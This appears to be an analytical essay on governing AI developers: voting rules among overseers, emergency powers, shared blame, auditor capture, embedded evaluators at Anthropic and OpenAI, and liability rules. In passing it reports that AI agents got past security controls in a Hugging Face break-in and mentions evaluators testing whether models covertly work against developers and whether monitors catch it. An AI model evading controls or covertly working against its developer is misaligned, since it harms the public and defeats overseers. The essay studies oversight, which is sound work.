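Suppose three overseers, A, B and C, decide by majority vote. A and C prefer releasing the model to restricting it, A and B prefer restricting it to withholding it, and B and C prefer withholding it to releasing it. A majority would therefore replace any decision with another, and the outcome depends on the order of the votes. Requiring unanimity would stop the cycle but freeze whatever policy was already in place. Tsebelis observes that when politicians can't change policy, judges and officials may make it themselves.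 With an AI system, the engineers who run it would probably step in, though nobody chose them as overseers.

Delay also helps competitors who have no overseers. If a careful developer is 30 days ahead of a careless one and waits 40 days before using each new model, it falls 10 days behind. The careless developer's model then becomes the most powerful in use, and the wait has made the world less safe. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a single government project could set one threshold for pausing without the risk of a less cautious company overtaking it.

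### Temporary powers and their limits

In the hospital emergency, one person needs to be able to act quickly, but that person doesn't need permanent control. The overseers could agree in advance that a duty officer may install a repair or return to an earlier version of the model, and that either change expires after 72 hours unless three overseers approve it. Returning to an approved version also makes it less dangerous to stop using the current one, because doctors would still have a system to use.

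A temporary power can become permanent if its holder can renew it alone. Under a 1976 American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents were still renewing it more than 45 years later. In 2019 Congress voted to end an emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and Congress lacked the two-thirds majorities to override him. The duty officer should therefore have no vote on an extension, and should not be able to declare the same emergency again when the 72 hours run out.

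Deadlines can also keep ordinary decisions moving, as they did at Intelsat, where some decisions needed fewer votes after 60 days. But a deadline favours whoever benefits when overseers don't respond. Under the 60-day limit in American drug law, thalidomide would have gone on sale if Kelsey had been slow. Deadlines are therefore better suited to decisions that overseers can reverse. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly suggests simple majorities for low-risk, reversible decisions and supermajorities for those that may be irreversible.

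The overseers can avoid cycling endlessly between proposals by letting one party draft a policy and the others only accept or reject it. This gives the drafter the advantage that the developer had in the waiting-period example, but not full control, because the others can reject the draft.

The argument about competitors is harder to answer. Putting one person in charge of the careful developer would remove its internal delays, but it would still have to compete with the careless one. Only a controller with power over every developer could end the race, and its mistakes or abuses would affect all of them. A common waiting period would also protect the careful developer's lead, but the developers or their governments would have to agree to it, and any of them could refuse. Without such an agreement, a developer 30 days ahead could wait 20 days and stay ahead, but would lose its lead if it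 waited 40.

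## Who is answerable when several overseers fail?

If five overseers agree to release a model and it does harm, each can blame the other four. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. Many officials contribute to a government's decisions in many ways, so it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result.

### Five votes and two fires

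Suppose five overseers vote on releasing a model to a hospital, and three approvals are enough. All five approve, and the model later corrupts patients' records. Each overseer can truthfully say that the release would have gone ahead without their vote. If only three had approved, any one of those three could have prevented it. So each overseer has a better excuse when more of them make the same mistake. A unanimity rule removes this excuse, but it also lets any one overseer cause a deadlock.

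Courts have faced the same problem. In 1920 the Minnesota Supreme Court heard a case in which a fire started by a railway's engine had merged with another fire and burned a man's property. The railway could argue that the other fire would have destroyed the property anyway, but the court held that the railway was liable if its own fire had played a substantial part in the damage.

Thompson preferred to assign blame by asking whether each person contributed to the outcome, and whether they did so knowingly and freely. Thompson rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that ignores the choices that people lower down made for themselves, and rejected blaming the whole group, because that treats a reviewer who objected the same as one who never opened the file.

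Several common excuses fail this test. People are responsible for what they did even if somebody else would have done it. Advisers share responsibility even though the person they advised could have ignored them, and most outside overseers of AI only advise. Ignorance excuses people only if they had no good reason to know better.

"Responsible" can mean three things, which may apply to different parties. A party is answerable if it must explain a decision, and liable if it must pay for the harm or accept a penalty. A party may also be responsible because it had the power to prevent the harm, whether or not anyone later asks it to explain or pay.

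Suppose an evaluator finds a flaw and reports it, the developer's chief executive releases the model anyway, and a patient at the hospital is harmed. The evaluator must answer for its report but couldn't have stopped the release. The hospital may owe the patient money although nobody told it about the flaw. The chief executive could have prevented the harm but may pay nothing personally, because the company pays. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a public explanation achieves little unless it can lead to a correction or a sanction.

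### Auditors in Gujarat

An overseer may also miss problems because its client would rather not hear about them. Suppose an evaluator makes a profit of $100,000 a year from testing one developer's models and values each year's profit at 90% of the previous year's. Its future contracts with that developer are then worth $100,000 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9), or $900,000. The evaluator would lose that much by reporting honestly if a critical report ended the relationship, but it would lose nothing if somebody else assigned the work without regard to what the last report said.

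Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. The state required plants that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers left 240 of them under the usual system and changed four things for the other 233:

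- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common pool.
- They sent technicians to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors partly for accuracy.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which is hard to explain by incompetence. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants' pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

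Because the researchers made all the changes at once, nobody can say how much the random assignment or the common pool achieved alone. The repeat measurements probably mattered a lot, and they would be harder to copy for AI. A technician can measure the same chimney again with the same instrument, but there is no standard instrument for measuring whether a model would deceive its developer. Gujarat also had plenty of auditors, while only a handful of organisations can assess the most advanced models. Random assignment would often just rotate the work among them, though it would still free each of them from having to please one developer.

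### Banks that chose their regulator

Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks had some choice about who supervised them. They could operate under a state or federal charter, and a lender that qualified as a savings institution came under a separate federal agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision. The agency relied on fees from the institutions it supervised, so it lost income if they left. In 2007 Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, changed its charter and moved from another federal regulator to the Office of Thrift Supervision.

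Washington Mutual was the largest bank supervised by the Office of Thrift Supervision and supplied 12–15% of the office's revenue. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation also oversaw the bank. It insured the bank's deposits and stood to lose money if the bank failed, so it had a strong motive to find fault. But the insurer's examiners depended on the thrift office for access to the bank, and a Senate investigation found in 2011 that the thrift office had restricted what they could see and resisted their attempts to lower the bank's rating. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008, in the largest bank failure in US history.

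Savings institutions specialise in mortgages, so their regulator would have fared badly in the housing crash however strict it was. *Inconsistent Regulators*, a 2014 paper by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, provides a better test of how much supervisors differ. It studied state-chartered banks, which state and federal examiners took turns inspecting on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners.

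A bank that could choose its examiner would therefore gain a lot by choosing a lenient one. But the study found no evidence that state examiners were lenient out of self-interest, such as the hope of a job at a bank. They seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources. Those being overseen can still seek out a lenient overseer even if it isn't corrupt.

### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

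Anthropic has compared METR's team of six to the government examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison is fair for access, but METR, unlike a bank examiner's agency, can't issue orders or fines.

In September 2026, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies what happens inside models). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out many of the terms.

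| Evaluator | Scope | Duration | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six people | Permanent, by Amodei's pledge | No company veto; narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Four months, with six people | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitors may follow | First phase covers one run | Independent, subject to redactions and delays |
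| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults | Six weeks | One report, on released models only; redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal activity during training | Ongoing | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

None of the evaluators can stop anything.

The terms have improved since the previous year. The sample contracts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required assessors to get written approval before publishing. They also made the contract terms confidential, along with anything an assessor discovered by using an unreleased model. Now Apollo can describe its terms in public, and OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. If a redaction weakens the evidence for a conclusion, Apollo can explain how.

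Apollo has less freedom to publish what employees tell it. It can do so only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The public would then know that a question had gone unanswered, but not what the employee had said.

One of the old restrictions survives in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. This is a serious gap. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Nearly all the agents in that incident were copies of an internal research model, so Transluce's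 terms would have barred it from publishing results about that model. Transluce will, however, give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can complain to the committee directly about its access or OpenAI's redactions.

OpenAI also has some influence over timing. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Software companies ask the same of people who find security holes, for the good reason that early publicity helps attackers. In their letter, the evaluators accept redactions to protect security, but only through a process with a time limit.

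### How far the agreements meet the evaluators' conditions

The letter, which AI Evaluator Forum published in September, set five minimum conditions: independence from the developer, several evaluators with different expertise, openness about methods and terms, protection from retaliation, and access equal to that of highly privileged employees. Under the letter's proposal, evaluators would also be able to speak privately with staff and directly with the board.

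By these standards, OpenAI's programme does well on the number and expertise of its evaluators. Transluce's line to the board committee is close to what the letter asked for, but evaluators' access falls well short of it. Transluce states that its own access is "not comparable" to that of an employee, although its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the letter two months earlier. An evaluator in this position can accept limited access or go without any while it holds out for better terms.

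OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet. The letter had cited one, AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document the conditions of its work.

Evaluators differ in their financial ties to the companies they assess. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Transluce isn't taking payment either. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its assessment looks much like contract work, and he cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned this down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with a company that might still want to buy it.

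Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the developer's goodwill for the access it needs. In the Gujarat experiment, plants could no longer choose or pay their auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators, and OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends.

GovAI recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter. Pilots of six weeks and four months fall far short of that, though Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027. GovAI also recommends that evaluators examine the security controls and permissions of a company's internal agents. None of the four at OpenAI has stated this as its focus, even though much of the demand for evaluators arose because agents got past such controls.

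Dividing the work this way creates its own many-hands problem. If a model causes harm through a weakness that none of the four examined, each report could be accurate, and readers might still have taken the four together as a general approval. Apollo will list the questions it couldn't assess, which helps, but somebody should do the same for the whole programme.

Mowshowitz thinks people should be glad that OpenAI voluntarily made these agreements with credible partners, and should also say plainly that they break Altman's promise. OpenAI says the agreements fulfill a different commitment, under an accord with the White House. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but interprets OpenAI's silence about Altman's promise as a retreat from it.

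By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were in dispute over the scope of the assessment. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had taken the assessment to cover "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, told EconoTimes that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding (*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

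OpenAI's announcement had promised access to several models and training checkpoints, and to records of flagged behaviour. If Meinke is right, Apollo may be able to say something about what that training rewarded, but little about whether models misbehaved when staff used them. At least the public heard about the disagreement while the pilot was still running, whereas under the 2025 contract terms Apollo might have had to keep quiet about it.

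### Sharing control or watching it

Embedded evaluators observe an AI company's decisions but don't share control over them, because Anthropic or OpenAI can still train or release a model even if every evaluator objects.

Observers can still change what happens by informing people who do have power. In November METR published a report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its model development, and NPR reported that the report prompted calls for new regulation. But influencing decisions this way is slow and uncertain. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

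Evaluators may also make a developer look safer than it is. On Thompson's view of advisers, evaluators are answerable for what they report and what they choose to leave out. It would be unreasonable to make them liable for a release they opposed and had no power to prevent.

A modest change would give the evaluators more influence without giving them a veto. The company's board could agree not to approve a release until it had read the evaluators' findings and published a reply to each serious objection. An obstructive evaluator could then delay a release only for as long as the board took to reply, and a board that overruled a warning would have to publish its reasons.

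### Staff who object

Employees often know things that a visitor wouldn't think to ask about. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. But employees who fear being fired are less likely to talk.

OpenAI has been accused of giving its staff reason for that fear. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a safety planning document with outside researchers for feedback, and that the company had also cited a memo to the board criticising its security. OpenAI said his concerns had not led to the dismissal. Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that further dismissals in 2026 showed the danger of letting AI companies oversee themselves. Koch works with AI whistleblowers and so sees such disputes mainly from their side.

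A developer needs to be able to dismiss people who leak, because some of its secrets, including its models' weights, would be dangerous in the wrong hands. But outsiders may be unable to tell whether someone was dismissed for leaking or for objecting, and the company holds most of the evidence.

American law on financial fraud protects employees who report it by shifting the burden of proof. If an employee of a listed company shows that reporting suspected fraud contributed to their dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. In 2025, California passed a law that protects staff responsible for safety at large AI developers when they report serious dangers. An embedded evaluator isn't on the payroll and would need similar protection in its contract, which the evaluators request in their letter.

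### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in on 16 November 2026, the same day the company announced its four evaluators. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

No person had directed the agents' individual steps, and OpenAI's engineers had not understood the early signs. If blame required one person who saw the whole danger and ignored it, there might be nobody to blame. "Foreseeable" is an easier test for the state to meet, because in ordinary negligence law it means what a reasonably careful party would have anticipated. Some courts have gone further and treated a company's knowledge as the sum of its employees' knowledge, as a federal appeals court did in a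 1987 case against the Bank of New England, but other courts have been wary of this idea.

The state could choose a defendant fairly easily because OpenAI had built the agents, set the tests, run the computers and watched the logs. If a competitor's monitor had been reading the transcripts and an evaluator had approved the test environment, OpenAI could have argued that the competitor and the evaluator shared the fault.

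This might reduce what victims recover in a private suit. Under a 1986 California measure, each defendant pays only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. If the developer and the hospital were equally at fault for $6 million in these damages, each would owe $3 million. If the court then assigned a third of the fault to an evaluator, the developer and the hospital would owe $2 million each, and the patient would have to collect the remaining $2 million from the evaluator, a nonprofit that might be unable to pay. The patient can still collect the full amount for medical bills and lost wages from any one of the defendants.

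A developer that has received a written warning will find it hard to claim in a later lawsuit that the harm was unforeseeable. This gives the warning some force, even if the evaluator has no power to stop the developer. It also gives the developer a reason to keep the evaluator's scope narrow.

### Giving each failure an owner

The simplest remedy is to assign duties before anything goes wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a developer record each important decision before acting on it, including who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision. The developer would also have to show that someone had used or tested its power to stop.

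Naming the person responsible may not do much on its own, judging by company auditing. Britain began requiring the partner in charge of an audit to sign it personally, and Joseph Carcello and Chan Li found in 2013 that audits had improved and become more expensive. But when American regulators made firms disclose the partner's name in a public filing, Lauren Cunningham and colleagues found little sign of improvement.

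Since 2016, British banks have had to go further and assign particular duties to named senior managers, whom regulators can punish for failing to take reasonable care. In the first such case against a chief executive, in 2018, regulators fined Jes Staley of Barclays £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. Staley kept his job, so even assigning a duty to a named person and penalizing failure may not deter someone rich.

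Judging overseers by outcomes risks punishing bad luck. If they are penalized for every harm they let through but not for the useful models they hold back, they will wrongly block more models. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge the decision rather than its outcome, and ask whether the person making it disclosed the evidence and responded to warnings. They compare an overseer judged by outcomes to a surgeon who keeps the death rate down by refusing the sickest patients.

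Publishing dissent would help to show which members of a group are to blame. If four overseers approve a release and one objects in writing, the objector doesn't share their blame. The objection has to come before the decision, because otherwise people could claim after an accident that they had doubts. Rosenbacke and colleagues would publish that somebody objected but give the name only to an independent supervisor, so that junior staff can object safely. Under the letter's proposal, evaluators would be free to say where they disagree with each other and with the company's employees.

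Overseers might protect themselves by objecting to everything. One way to discourage this is to require them to state, with each objection, what harm they predict and what evidence would settle the matter. Over time, the board could see whose warnings had been worth heeding.

An overseer that finds something serious should also have a duty to escalate it. American law has imposed such a duty on the auditors of listed companies since 1995. An auditor that finds a significant illegal act must report it to the board if management has not dealt with it. The board then has one business day to tell the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. If it doesn't, the auditor must give the Commission its report within another business day, even if it resigns. Investors can't sue the auditor over what that report says.

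Transluce's agreement covers only the first part of this route, since disagreements go to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee. A duty to report beyond the company would have to name an agency that can act and has staff who understand the findings. It would also have to override the evaluator's confidentiality agreement.

Adding overseers should not weaken liability. Suppose a careful check costs $2 million and removes a 10% chance of a $100 million disaster, preventing $10 million of harm on average. A single overseer liable for the whole loss would pay for the check. But if six overseers always split the loss equally, each would save only about $1.7 million by checking, so none would pay for it. Sagan feared this kind of shirking among guards, and a law that split liability this way would encourage it.

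Courts can avoid this by making only the careless overseers pay. If five of the six checked properly, they owe nothing, and the one that skipped its check owes the full $100 million. But this works only if a court can tell afterwards who was careful, and even then a small evaluator can't pay $100 million.

International agreements on nuclear accidents make a plant's operator liable for the damage even if it wasn't at fault, and however many suppliers contributed. They also require the operator to carry insurance. Victims therefore know whom to sue, and the operator can't reduce what it owes by blaming others. But suppliers have less to fear from their own mistakes, and the agreements usually allow a cap on what the operator pays.

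Applied to AI, the same rule would make the developer liable for harm from releasing a dangerous model, no matter how many overseers had approved it. The hospital would remain liable for using the model in ways it knew were unsafe. An evaluator would owe damages only for its own misconduct, such as hiding a finding. But an overseer that could block a release should answer publicly for how it used that power, including any decision not to use it.
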